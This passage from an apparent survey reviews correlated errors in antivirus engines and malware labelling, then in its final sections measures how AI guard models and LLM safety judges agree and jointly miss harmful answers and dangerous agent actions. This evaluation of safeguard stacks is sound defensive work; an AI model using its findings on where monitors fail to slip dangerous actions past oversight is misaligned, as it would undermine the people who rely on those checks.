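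VirusTotal's rule on contributing an engine ended one kind of free riding, in which a company used other vendors' verdicts without sharing its own. But a vendor can run its own engine on VirusTotal and still base many of its detections on the results it receives in return, so the rule does not guarantee that a contributor's verdicts are independent.

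## Tests on new files whose true nature is known

Vendors that learn from each other's verdicts can all repeat the same mistake, so agreement between engines does not prove that a file is malicious. If researchers label files by how many engines flag them and then test the engines against those labels, malware that every engine misses counts as a harmless file correctly passed, and a harmless file that many engines flag counts as malware correctly caught. A fair test needs files whose nature the researchers know from another source. The files should also be new to the engines, because verdicts on well-known malware mainly show which vendors have already learned to detect it.

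*Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* describes an extreme case. For a practical course, a student modified K9 Mail, an open-source email app, into ransomware that locks up a victim's files and demands payment. Every engine on VirusTotal classified the app as benign in February 2017 and still did about three years later, even after new scans. Anyone who took labels from VirusTotal would have listed it as harmless, however many detections they required to call an app malicious.

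### Files made for the test

Alongside their year of daily scans, Zhu and colleagues prepared 356 files whose true nature they knew. They started with four ransomware programs, each already detected by 49 to 56 of the 65 engines. They made 120 new versions of these programs using two commercial protection tools, 60 with each tool. Software companies use such tools to keep others from copying or studying their code, so their use is not in itself a sign that a file is malicious. The researchers ran every new version in a virtual machine to confirm that it still did its damage. They chose ransomware because its effects are easy to check and because the vendors of 57 engines advertised protection against it.

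They packaged 80 harmless files in the same way, made from a Windows text editor and their own sorting program. They also compiled 156 ordinary harmless programs, mostly from two open-source projects, and left them unpackaged. VirusTotal had never scanned any of the 356 files before. It then scanned them every day for 70 to 105 days in the summer of 2019.

The packaged harmless files are the most useful part of the design because they show whether an engine is reacting to the packaging. An engine that analyzes what a program does should flag only the packaged ransomware, but one that reacts to the packaging will also flag the packaged text editor.

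The test is smaller than the number of files suggests. Four ransomware programs and two tools give only eight combinations, and the 80 packaged harmless files come from two programs. One good detection rule could catch dozens of files at once. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is small and lacks variety, and explain that checking each file by hand took a lot of work.

### The first day and the last

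The engines detected more of the malware on the last day than on the first. By the end, 49 of the 65 engines (75.4%) detected nearly all the files made with one of the tools, but only 16 (24.6%) detected nearly all those made with the other. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 20% to 50% of the engines detected fewer than half of the malware files.

Most of these engines had recognised the four original programs, so new packaging alone hid known ransomware from many of them. The improvement over three months is harder to interpret because, as with the City University uploads, the test itself gave vendors the files to study. A customer who encounters new ransomware on the day of its release depends on first-day detection.

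Hand-checked Android apps show a similar gap between old and new malware. *Towards Accurate Labeling* used two sets of 100 apps. Typically, 15 to 20 engines flagged each malicious app in the older set, while an average of about seven flagged those developed in 2019. The labels were not fully independent of the engines, because the people who assigned them consulted VirusTotal as well as analysing the apps themselves. However, they overruled the engines where they saw malicious behaviour.

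### A shared shortcut

The engines raised almost no false alarms on the 156 ordinary programs. On the packaged harmless files, about 75% of engines raised at least one false alarm, and about 25% flagged more than 70% of the files. The engines that did badly included AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec, which earlier papers had treated as especially reputable. These engines also caught most of the packaged malware, so they would have ranked among the best in a test without packaged harmless files.

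Other engines had almost no false alarms but missed most of the malware. Jiangmin, Zillya and Kaspersky did best, detecting most of the malware with relatively few false alarms. Zhu and colleagues conclude that many of the other engines treated packaging as a sign of malware without analysing the files carefully.

In *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues found the same behaviour with a larger variety of harmless programs. They packaged 613 program files from a fresh installation of Windows 10 and submitted them to VirusTotal, where 564 (92%) drew flags from more than ten engines each. Six of the engines rely on machine learning and examine files without running them, and 553 of the files drew flags from at least five of those six. The paper also describes a 2013 test in which Lakshman Nataraj packaged 16,663 harmless Windows files with four tools. For three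 of the tools, 96.7% of the files drew at least ten flags.

Packaging is only weak evidence that a file is malicious. In data that Aghakhani and colleagues obtained from a security vendor, about 75% of malware was packaged, but so were up to 50% of harmless files. At those rates, learning that a file is packaged multiplies the odds that it is malicious by only 1.5. They also cite a study of three million downloads from 2014 that found packaging in 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones, a difference too small to be of much use.

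Separately built engines can learn this shortcut without copying each other. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on packaged malware and unpackaged harmless files, and it raised many false alarms on packaged harmless files. In another experiment, they packaged the malware with one group of tools and the harmless files with another. The classifier then judged new files by their packaging tool, not by what the program inside did. Adding packaged harmless files to the training data helped considerably, but not for tools the classifier had never seen. When the researchers left one tool at a time out of the training data, the false alarm rates for three of the omitted tools reached 44%, 47% and 83%.

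Vendors whose training data contain the same gap can therefore make the same errors. If researchers take their training labels from VirusTotal, packaged harmless files also enter their data labeled as malware, and the new classifier can learn the same shortcut as the old engines.

Some vendors adopted the shortcut deliberately. The antivirus company VirusBuster started blacklisting packaging tools in December 2006. Virus Bulletin's *Exepacker blacklisting* (2007) describes packaging tools as the most controversial subject at an antivirus testing workshop in Reykjavik that year. Some participants defended flagging any file made with such a tool because malware authors were the main users. Others objected that this judges a program without any information about its main code.

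The shortcut affects some kinds of files more than others. *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings* (2021) tested engines on programs for internet-connected devices. Packaging harmless files misled only two engines, but packaging malicious files lowered their detection.

More recent results for Android are mixed. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online Malware Detection*, packaged 15,595 apps and compared each engine's verdicts before and after. They also measured the effect of a new digital signature alone, to identify verdict changes unrelated to packaging.

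| Engine | Clean verdicts that became malicious after packaging | After a new signature only |
|---|---|---|
| K7GW | 100% | 36.0% |
| ESET-NOD32 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Ikarus | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| Trustlook | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| Microsoft | 73.2% | 11.6% |
| Fortinet | 9.4% | 6.5% |

For the remaining engines, the share was below 10%. Many of the new labels named the packaging rather than any particular malware, so these vendors may have meant them as warnings about the packaging. Not every changed verdict was a false alarm, since an engine's "clean" apps could include malware it had missed. Many of the harmless apps counted as harmless only because no engine on VirusTotal had flagged them.

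Other engines reacted in the opposite way. Tencent's engine changed 99.3% of its malicious verdicts to clean once the apps were packaged. ESET's engine flags packaged apps of every kind, so a buyer would learn little from its flag about whether a packaged app is malicious. In a test on packaged malware alone, however, ESET and Tencent would look like an ideal pair, because ESET flags nearly everything that Tencent misses.

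### What the shortcut does to voting

Zhu and colleagues measured the precision and recall of threshold rules. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malware that the rule flags. They tested the rules on the 120 malware files twice, once with the ordinary harmless programs and once with the packaged ones.

| Engines counted | With ordinary harmless files | With packaged harmless files |
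|---|---|---|
| All 65 | Any threshold from 2 to 15 works well | 95% precision needs about 45 to 55 flags and loses about half of the malware |
| Nine "reputable" engines | One or two flags work best; requiring all nine loses half of the malware | Precision above 90% costs about half of the malware |

On ordinary files, a low threshold is accurate and, as the daily scans showed, mostly stable, because engines rarely raise false alarms on the same file. They do so on packaged files, where about 16 engines each flagged more than 70% of the harmless ones. These engines alone produced an average of more than 11 flags per harmless packaged file.

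If a threshold just under 45 flags still gave less than 95% precision while catching at least half of the malware, at least four of the 80 harmless files must have had about 44 flags each. Most users would take that many flags as proof that a file is malicious.

Even the 95% figure depends on the share of files that are malicious. In this test, 120 of the 200 packaged files were malicious, so a rule that flagged everything would have 60% precision. A rule that catches half of the malware at 95% precision can flag up to three of the 80 harmless files, a false alarm rate of 3.75%. If only one packaged file in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1.3%.

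The any-flag rule is even more exposed, because a single engine that relies on the shortcut is enough to make a stack block over 70% of such files. Adding a second engine of this kind would improve detection little, and neither a vote between the two nor a stricter threshold would correct their shared error. Zhu and colleagues suggest relying on engines that perform well on packaged files, but their small test is a weak basis for choosing specific vendors.

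Other researchers have also settled on fairly low thresholds. On the hand-checked Android apps, requiring between three and six flags worked best, but a threshold of four caught eight of the ten newer malicious apps in September 2019 and only six in November. *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends at least four flags and warns that higher thresholds miss much more malware. For PDF documents, *From Attachments to SEO* (2023) set aside the two largest groups of similar documents and found that the flag counts of malicious and harmless files in the rest overlapped considerably, so no threshold could separate them cleanly.

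*EMBER2024* (2025), a large data set for testing malware classifiers, labels a file malicious only if at least five engines with no known ties, such as licensing, flag it. This rule cannot remove a shortcut that unrelated vendors have learned separately.

*EMBER2024* also labels a file benign if no engine flags it in a new scan at least 30 days after its first submission. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a data set of macOS programs, found that some unflagged files were later linked to malicious behaviour, so it requires additional evidence of trustworthiness before it labels an unflagged file harmless with high confidence.

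Despite these problems, scanning with many engines can outperform the alternatives. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024) compared VirusTotal with several specialised tools on known malicious software packages and harmless Linux packages. VirusTotal had the best balance between catching the malicious packages and passing the harmless ones.

### Phishing sites built for a test

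Researchers can also be sure whether a web page is malicious if they build it themselves. In March and April 2019, Peng and colleagues set up 36 phishing sites for their main experiment. Half imitated PayPal's login page, and half imitated that of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The sites in each half had identical content but different, newly registered addresses. The researchers repeatedly submitted the sites to VirusTotal, which worked with 68 vendors of web scanners.

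Only 15 vendors flagged any of the sites in the first two weeks. The best three, Netcraft, Emsisoft and Fortinet, all flagged the same 26 sites and missed the same ten, or 28%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 30%. Phi between any two of them was therefore 1, and the three combined missed as many sites as each did alone. If their misses had been independent, the three combined would have missed about 2% of the sites, or less than one site.

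Differences in difficulty cannot easily explain this pattern, because the sites in each half differed only in their addresses. Malwarebytes, BitDefender and ESET also flagged exactly the same 15 sites. Peng and colleagues suspect that some vendors copy or synchronise their blocklists, but did not test this.

Detection depended heavily on which organisation a phishing site imitated. On VirusTotal, none of the 68 vendors flagged any of the 18 sites imitating the IRS in the first week, though many had flagged sites imitating PayPal by then. Peng and colleagues suggest that vendors' classifiers have had more training on PayPal imitations because phishers produce so many of them. Some vendors began to flag the IRS imitations only after the researchers submitted the addresses directly to individual vendors' scanners.

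The paper states that at least ten vendors flagged every PayPal site in the first week, but its totals contradict this. The vendors raised a total of 149 flags on the 18 PayPal sites in two weeks, or about eight per site. Nine vendors flagged 14 PayPal sites each, so they may all have missed the same four.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed the underlying construction of four PayPal pages without changing their appearance. An unaltered page had received an average of 12.1 flags. Two pages altered in one way averaged 4.5, and two altered in another way averaged 2. Each page still had at least one flag, so the any-flag rule would have caught all four, but a rule requiring four flags would have missed three.

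*Canary in Twitter Mine* (2023) collected web addresses from phishing reports that users had posted on Twitter and had VirusTotal scan them at least a week later. Using the pages' content, screenshots and registration records, the study confirmed 2,635 phishing sites that none of VirusTotal's scanners, which come from dozens of security vendors, had detected.

### VirusTotal versions and vendors' own products

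Eighteen of the web-scanning vendors also offered their own scanners, and Peng and colleagues submitted two of the phishing sites to each. Eight vendors' own scanners flagged a site that the same vendor's version on VirusTotal had not flagged. Later that week, VirusTotal showed the new detection for only one of them, Netcraft. The researchers think VirusTotal may run reduced versions of some scanners or lack permission to use the full ones. VirusTotal's records for web addresses can therefore make a vendor look worse than it is.

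For files, the difference mostly went the other way. Zhu and colleagues installed 36 vendors' desktop products and had them scan the same 356 files on four days, without an internet connection. The desktop products generally raised fewer false alarms but missed more malware than the VirusTotal versions. The desktop product had higher precision for 26 vendors, and the VirusTotal version detected more malware for 25. The gap was most extreme for ZoneAlarm, Tencent and Qihoo 360, whose VirusTotal versions detected most files in one of the malware sets while their desktop products detected none.

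Some products depend on the vendor's servers, so the researchers repeated the test with an internet connection. The results changed for 13 products, nine of which then detected more malware. The gap narrowed but did not disappear. This result agrees with the earlier comparison by Algaith and colleagues. Both tests are limited because the desktop products only scanned the files and had no chance to stop a running program.

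Bitdefender's results on Android were an exception to this pattern. According to *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, the Bitdefender version on VirusTotal detected none of the malicious apps in the two hand-checked sets. Bitdefender's phone app detected 56.5% of those in the older set and 20% in the newer one. VirusTotal appeared to be running a version made for Windows.

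A joint miss rate from VirusTotal can therefore be higher or lower than the rate for the products a customer would install, depending on the vendors and the type of threat. A buyer who wants to know which threats two products both miss has to test the installed products.

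## Disagreement over malware families

Engines that all flag a file can still disagree about which malware it is. Malware researchers group malicious files derived from the same source code into families. When an engine flags a file, it returns a short text that may include a family label, the engine's name for the family. A stack that only has to block the file doesn't need the label, but the label matters more to people who have to remove the malware, link it to earlier attacks or decide how urgently to investigate.

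### One file with ten labels

*AVCLASS* (Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues, 2016) lists the labels that ten engines returned for the same file. It presents AVClass, a free tool that turns such a list into one family name. The right-hand column shows the name that AVClass found in each label.

| Engine | Full text | Name found |
|---|---|---|
| VIPRE | Outbrowse (fs) | outbrowse |
| AVG | Outbrowse.Q | outbrowse |
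| F-Prot | W32/Solimba.B!Eldorado | solimba |
| Avast | Win32:Solimba-D [PUP] | solimba |
| BitDefender | Gen:Adware.Solimba.1 | solimba |
| Emsisoft | Gen:Adware.Solimba.1 (B) | Removed as a copy |
| Avira | PUA/Firseria.Gen | firseria |
| Kaspersky | not-virus:MSIL.Firseria.c | firseria |
| K7GW | Unwanted-Program ( 0049365d1 ) | 0049365d1 |
| Agnitum | Trojan.Adware!VIApHWnNQWk | None |

All ten engines flagged the file, but each gave it a different label. Some differences are only in format. F-Prot writes "W32" for Windows where Avast writes "Win32", and each vendor adds its own codes for variants and detection rules. In 1991, the Computer Antivirus Research Organization proposed a standard format that began with the family name, but vendors never fully adopted it. According to Maggi (2011), vendors and researchers used to name viruses after whatever characteristic they found interesting.

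Solimba and Firseria are aliases for the same family, so five of the engines agree even though they use different names. K7GW and Agnitum gave only generic descriptions. VIPRE and AVG do disagree with the others, because they named Outbrowse, a different adware family.

Engines can also differ in how finely they divide malware. *AVMiner* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a malicious script that engines named in two different ways, both correct. Some named it for the links it hid in a web page, and others for the purpose of those links, which was to manipulate search results.

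### How AVClass picks a name

AVClass needs only the engines' texts, not the file itself. It works in five steps:

1. It removes duplicate texts. Vendors format their texts so differently that an exact match almost always means that one engine copied another or that both belong to one vendor. Emsisoft adds "(B)" to copied texts, so AVClass strips this ending first.
2. It cuts off uninformative endings and splits the rest into words at the punctuation marks.
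3. It discards words of fewer than four letters and generic words such as "trojan" and "adware". By default, a word counts as generic if it appears in the texts for more than eight known families and is not itself a family name.
4. It replaces aliases with one standard name, so "solimba" becomes "firseria".
5. It counts how many engines used each name, drops names that only one engine used and picks the most common.

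Firseria wins in the example, with five votes to two for Outbrowse. The vote is by plurality, so the name with the most votes wins even without a majority, such as with five votes from ten engines.

AVClass finds aliases by checking how often two names occur together. For names A and B, it calculates

(files with both names) / (files with name A).

If the result exceeds 0.94 and the two names occur together on more than 20 files, AVClass treats A as an alias of B. But engines that regularly mistake one family for another produce the same pattern as engines that use two names for one family. The rule can also miss real aliases, such as Firseria and Solimba, which are listed separately among the ten largest families in one collection that Sebastián and colleagues tested.

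A few engines may be enough to detect most malware, but naming its family takes many more. In the largest collection, of 7.25 million files, AVClass could not name a family for 19.2% because the engines gave them only generic labels. With labels from only ten engines, it could not name a family for 51.4%, and with four engines the figure was 77.9%.

The successor tool, AVClass2 (Sebastián and Caballero, 2020), also keeps information about behaviour, file type and general class of malware. It can combine related descriptions. If two engines call a file a worm and three others report that it spreads by itself, AVClass2 counts five engines for self-spreading, since worms do this by definition. It ignores the label "trojan", which has become a default for malware without a more specific class and would otherwise apply to 86% of the 42.5 million files in the study.

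### Family names from published reports

AVClass grouped files well in its original tests, but several of the reference collections had taken their family names from antivirus engines. In *MOTIF*, Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) built a more independent test from the technical reports that security organisations publish about particular attacks. They reviewed thousands of reports from 14 organisations, covering January 2016 to January 2021, and accepted a file only if a detailed analysis clearly named its family. The collection has 3,095 Windows programs from 454 families. They found 968 aliases for these families, including 15 for WannaCry.

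AVClass named the correct family for only 46.8% of the files. It was better at grouping related files than at naming them, so some of its groups were largely correct but had the wrong name. A majority vote among the engines' family names gave these results:

| Result of the majority vote | Files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| Correct family | 1,178 | 38.1% |
| Wrong family | 719 | 23.2% |
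| No majority | 1,198 | 38.7% |

Joyce and colleagues report that majority voting was 62.1% accurate, excluding files without a majority. Researchers often discard such files, which makes the collection easier to classify because engines tend to agree on well-known malware.

Most of the errors came from the engines' labels rather than from AVClass's processing of them. For 577 files (18.6%), no engine gave the correct family name or a known alias, so no voting rule could have found the right name. For another 357, the correct name appeared only once. The engines often named a variant, a similar family, or the group behind the attack instead.

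MOTIF is a hard test because organisations write reports about malware they consider important. Almost a third of its files come from groups that carry out targeted attacks. Without these files, majority voting's accuracy rises only to 68.1%, again counting only files with a majority, so targeted attacks explain just a small part of the low accuracy.

Rare families make the problem harder. Most families in MOTIF have five or fewer files, and 131 have only one. The researchers tested whether machine learning could recognise that a file belonged to an unfamiliar family. They trained three models without the 131 single-file families, then tested them on those files and 297 others. The best model found 38% of the unfamiliar files, and one model found none. When the other two marked a file as unfamiliar, they were right 23% and 27% of the time, compared with 31% for picking files at random.

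Tools that assign family names can also fall behind as new malware appears. Chen and colleagues report that AVClass could not label about 40% of samples from 2020, and AVClass2 could not label about 20%. They blame fixed rules that need constant updates.

### Counting related engines once

AVClass removes a label only if it exactly matches another, so two products that share an engine but format their labels differently still get two votes. The ClarAVy tool (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025), like the *MalDICT* software, counts matching names from related products as one vote.

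Suppose Bitdefender's engine and four products that license it assign a file to family A, while three unrelated engines assign it to family B. A wins a simple vote by five to three, but B wins by three to one if products that share an engine are grouped and each group gets one vote. A product that gives the file a different family name from the rest of its group keeps its own vote, since it may have analysed the file separately.

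Duplicates can greatly affect the count of engines that agree. For the malicious script from *AVMiner*, AVMiner kept duplicates and counted 12 engines that named the hidden links. AVClass2 counted seven because it removed texts that probably came from a shared source.

ClarAVy also ignores generic placeholder names, such as McAfee's "Artemis" and Bitdefender's "Razy". It then estimates how often each engine confuses one family with another. Because the true families are unknown, it starts with provisional labels, uses them to estimate each engine's errors, corrects the labels accordingly and repeats until the results settle. This method can identify an engine that is unreliable for a particular family, but if most engines make the same mistake, it may accept the wrong label as correct.

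Joyce and colleagues compared ClarAVy with earlier tools on MOTIF and on 9,847 files from MalPedia, a collection whose family names come from public reports and detection rules. The earlier tools included AVClass++ (a modified version of AVClass), TagClass (which splits the texts differently) and Euphony (a tool for Android malware; Hurier, Suarez-Tangil and Dash, 2017, *Euphony*). The table shows the share of files for which each tool named the correct family or one of its aliases.

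| Tool | MOTIF | MalPedia |
|---|---|---|
| Euphony | 29.2% | Ran out of memory |
| TagClass, plurality vote | 37.4% | 33.9% |
| AVClass++ | 44.1% | 41.1% |
| AVClass, newer version | 51.4% | 43.8% |
| Same, with updated word lists | 54.1% | 44.1% |
| ClarAVy, plurality vote | 60.0% | 51.2% |
| ClarAVy, full method | 64.2% | 56.9% |

ClarAVy beat the best version of AVClass by about 10 percentage points on MOTIF and 13 on MalPedia. It achieved more than half of each gain with a plurality vote, probably mainly by reading the texts and matching aliases more accurately. Counting related engines once is sensible, but its benefit is unknown because the comparison does not isolate its effect.

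Even the full method was wrong for more than a third of the files. In many of these errors, it chose a closely related family. For example, of the 168 MalPedia files it wrongly assigned to the Zeus family, 133 belonged to variants built from Zeus's source code.

### Agreement on detection but not on names

Android researchers have measured antivirus engines' agreement on detection separately from their agreement on names. In *On the Lack of Consensus in Anti-Virus Decisions*, Hurier, Allix and colleagues examined 66 engines' verdicts on about two million apps and compared three ways of selecting malware for a study. One accepted any app that at least one engine had flagged. Another required flags from two of ten popular engines and excluded adware. The third used a small collection that other researchers had checked by hand.

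They defined several measures that run from 0 to 1. Synchronicity is the share of apps flagged by the engine with fewer detections that the other engine also flagged, averaged over pairs of engines. Divergence is 0 if all engines that flag an app give it the same label and 1 if each gives a different one. Consensuality measures how widely engines share an app's most common label.

| | Any engine | Two of ten engines | Checked by hand |
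|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 689,209 | 44,615 | 1,248 |
| Synchronicity | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Divergence | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Consensuality | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

With the two stricter selections, engines agreed more on which apps were malicious but less on what to call them. The measures overstate the disagreement because they compare the full text of each label, so "Solimba.1" and "Solimba-D" would count as different labels. Some of the agreement in the first column may come from related engines that return identical labels.

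In *An Analysis of Android Malware Classification Services*, Rashed and Suarez-Tangil used AVClass2 to extract family names before comparing engines. In their collection of Android malware, the highest overlap between any two engines was 52% for detections and 29% for families. The ten engines with the most detections gave a recognisable family name for an average of 53% of the apps they flagged, and K7GW never gave one.

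Some engines labelled apps by the packaging tool instead of the malware. ESET's engine labelled 193,000 apps, or 12% of those it flagged, with the name of Jiagu, a Chinese packaging tool. Fortinet's most common label, applied to 103,000 apps, also included that name. When both engines label an app "Jiagu", they may agree only on the packaging tool. Tests with packaged harmless files showed that such agreement is weak evidence that the contents are malicious.

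Specific names can be wrong too, even when two tools agree on them. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares family names from expert reports on 8,172 malicious Android apps with the names produced by AVClass2 and ClarAVy. Both tools named a family for 7,243 of the apps. They were both correct for 55.7% of these and agreed on the same wrong family for 25.4%, so when they agreed, they were wrong about 31% of the time. Both tools use the same engines' detection labels, so a second tool adds little confirmation.

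These shared errors also affect classifiers that learn from the labels. One classifier named 96.8% of apps correctly after training on the expert names, but only 62.2% after training on ClarAVy's. When Bai and colleagues replaced the same share of expert names with random wrong ones, the classifier still named 88.1% correctly. Random errors partly cancel out, but a classifier can learn a consistent error. However, the classifier still grouped most related apps together, so part of the gap comes from mismatched names.

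### When disagreement is a warning

Engines can all protect the customer from an app even if they disagree about its name. In *AndroTruth*, at least 42 engines flagged each app from the Cookiethief family, but a Kaspersky report assigned one related app to a family called Youzicheng, while an IBM report assigned it to Cookiethief and described different behaviour. A stack using the any-flag rule would block such an app under either name. Low agreement on names is therefore not evidence that two engines catch different malware.

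Engines can also appear to agree when none of them has identified the family. Kaspersky's engine gave the generic name "Agent" to 270 apps from the spyware family CarbonSteal and 138 from the banking malware Godfather. If several engines return "Agent" or "Artemis" for a file, they may all have matched it to a general rule without anyone analysing what it does. This is easier to overlook than a disagreement because the engines don't contradict each other. The file may still belong to a new family, and the next version may not match the same rule.

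An analyst looking for new threats should therefore first merge aliases, set aside generic names and count related engines once. These steps mostly remove noise, and the disagreement that remains is more informative, especially if unrelated engines name several families with no known connection, or if many engines flag the file but none assigns it a family. Joyce and colleagues found that files with few detections or much disagreement were the hardest for ClarAVy to label. ClarAVy uses such signs to calculate a confidence score, and on MOTIF its labels were about 90% accurate when the score was at least 70%.

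Analysts can examine files with low scores sooner, but a low score does not show that the malware is new. AVClass found no name for about 1.4 million files in its largest collection, far too many to treat each as a new family. In MOTIF, no engine correctly named some files that a public report had already identified.

An unfamiliar name that several unrelated engines start to use is a better sign of a new malware family. AVClass2 keeps such names instead of discarding them as errors. When Sebastián and Caballero first ran it on 3.1 million Android apps collected in 2019, 65% of the apps had at least one term that was not on the tool's list. The tool then used data on which terms appeared together to add 486 entries, 97% of them malware families. These families were new to the tool but not necessarily to the vendors, who had already named them. This method cannot reveal a threat that no vendor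 has analysed, because the threat has no name yet.

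## Measurements on AI guard models and safeguard stacks

Most guard models return only "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a broad category, so researchers can compare their verdicts without first reconciling different names for the same threat, as they must with antivirus vendors' malware family names. Several groups have measured how often guards from different developers agree, but far fewer have measured how often two guards miss the same harmful item, which is the figure a buyer needs.

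### Agreement between guards

As with antivirus engines, agreement between guards may simply mean that both are right. If every item has one correct verdict, two guards disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. Suppose they are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of the items and disagree on a share d. The share on which both are wrong is then

(e₁ + e₂ − d) / 2.

The rate at which two guards agree is little evidence of how many errors they share unless their error rates are also known. If each guard is wrong on 5% of items, they share no errors when they agree on 90% of items, and half of their errors when they agree on 95%. If each is wrong on 20% of items, they share three quarters of their errors when they agree on 90%.

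*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and Allen AI's WildGuard. The guards judged answers that five open models gave to 346 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles to draw on. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. Given how often each guard flagged an answer, these values imply that each pair agreed on roughly 84% to 90% of answers.

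The guards flagged similar shares of answers overall but differed widely by topic.

| Topic of the question | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

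ShieldGemma has no category for fraud or financial crime, so its low rates there probably reflect what Google built it to detect. A second guard would help its users catch such answers, but so would a single guard with a broader policy.

These figures cannot show which guard was right, because Indira Saravanan and Fraser had no independent labels. They counted an answer as unsafe if two of the three guards flagged it. Among the answers this vote counted as safe, they read accurate answers to harmful questions and noticed possible shared misses. Some of these answers, typically descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes, probably deserved a flag, but the researchers do not report how many.

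A general language model can also act as a guard if it receives a written policy and returns a verdict. Researchers call such a model a judge. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges from four developers assess records of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands or using websites. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 63%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to 88%, for GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. If every record has one correct verdict, 63% agreement means at least one of the two judges is wrong on at least 18.5% of records. However, the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous records.

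They also reworded the policy, with human annotators confirming that its meaning hadn't changed, and checked which verdicts flipped. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond the random variation between identical runs. Different judges rarely flipped on the same records. For every pair of judges, both flipped on less than 20% of the records where at least one did, and for two pairs on less than 5%. Two judges that each flip on a random 10% of records would overlap by about 5% on this measure.

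A second judge may therefore often correct errors that the policy's wording causes in the first. But this test cannot detect an error that both judges make under every wording, because neither verdict flips. The benefit of a second judge may also shrink as models improve, since the stronger GPT-5.6-sol flipped no more often on reworded policies than on identical ones.

### Shared errors in general language models

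*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures shared errors directly, though not in guard models. It uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models) and Hugging Face's (349 models). For each pair of models, it counts how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

When both models in a pair got a question wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

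Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face's leaderboard after adjustment for accuracy and other features. Accuracy had a much larger effect on Helm, where agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, even if they came from different companies. Leading models from different companies may therefore share more errors than weak models from the same company.

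Some pairs of models with no known connection matched almost perfectly. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. This resembles the unexplained similarity between the antivirus engines of Microsoft, McAfee and Cyren.

The 60% figure does not apply to guards, because each item has only one possible wrong verdict and two guards that misjudge it must agree. The relevant measure for guards is how often both misjudge the same item. Most guards start out as general language models and might inherit the errors those models share, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

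Shared errors can also distort a test of guards. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, most models less accurate than that one scored too high, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers that matched its own counted as correct. Anyone who tests guards against labels from a language model runs a similar risk, as do malware researchers who take their labels from VirusTotal.

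### Judges from several vendors

Newer models still share errors. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often they miss the same dangerous actions by AI agents. Yang cites the antivirus studies by Bishop, Gashi and their colleagues as earlier work on the same question. For AI safeguards, Yang found only one earlier measurement of this kind, in a previous version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study.

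The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as commands to run on a computer. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough to block. Nobody had adapted them to get past the detectors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) each judged every action. A fifth detector, which used no language model, compared the text with 174 fixed patterns, much as an antivirus engine compares a file with its signatures.

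Detectors could also refer an action to a human for review, and these referrals count as misses in the table below. The expected numbers are for the case where the two detectors' misses are independent.

| Pair of detectors | Misses by each alone | Joint misses expected | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, Claude Opus | 76, 61 | 8 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet | 76, 107 | 15 | 52 |
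| Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet | 61, 107 | 12 | 53 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku | 55, 76 | 7 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | 55, 61 | 6 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet | 55, 107 | 11 | 32 |
| Fixed patterns, GPT-5.5 | 78, 55 | 8 | 10 |
| Fixed patterns, Claude Haiku | 78, 76 | 11 | 14 |
| Fixed patterns, Claude Opus | 78, 61 | 8 | 7 |
| Fixed patterns, Claude Sonnet | 78, 107 | 15 | 14 |

For every pair of judges, the number of actions both missed was at least three times the expected number, and phi ranged from 0.33 to 0.60. Phi between the fixed patterns and a judge was close to zero, from −0.03 to 0.05.

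Adding a model from a different vendor helped only slightly more than adding another from the same vendor. A company that uses Claude Haiku would still miss 35 of the 560 actions after adding Claude Opus, and 31 after adding GPT-5.5. Adding the fixed patterns would leave only 14, although they miss more by themselves than Opus or GPT-5.5 does. Of the 32 actions that all three Claude models missed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 and the fixed patterns caught 28.

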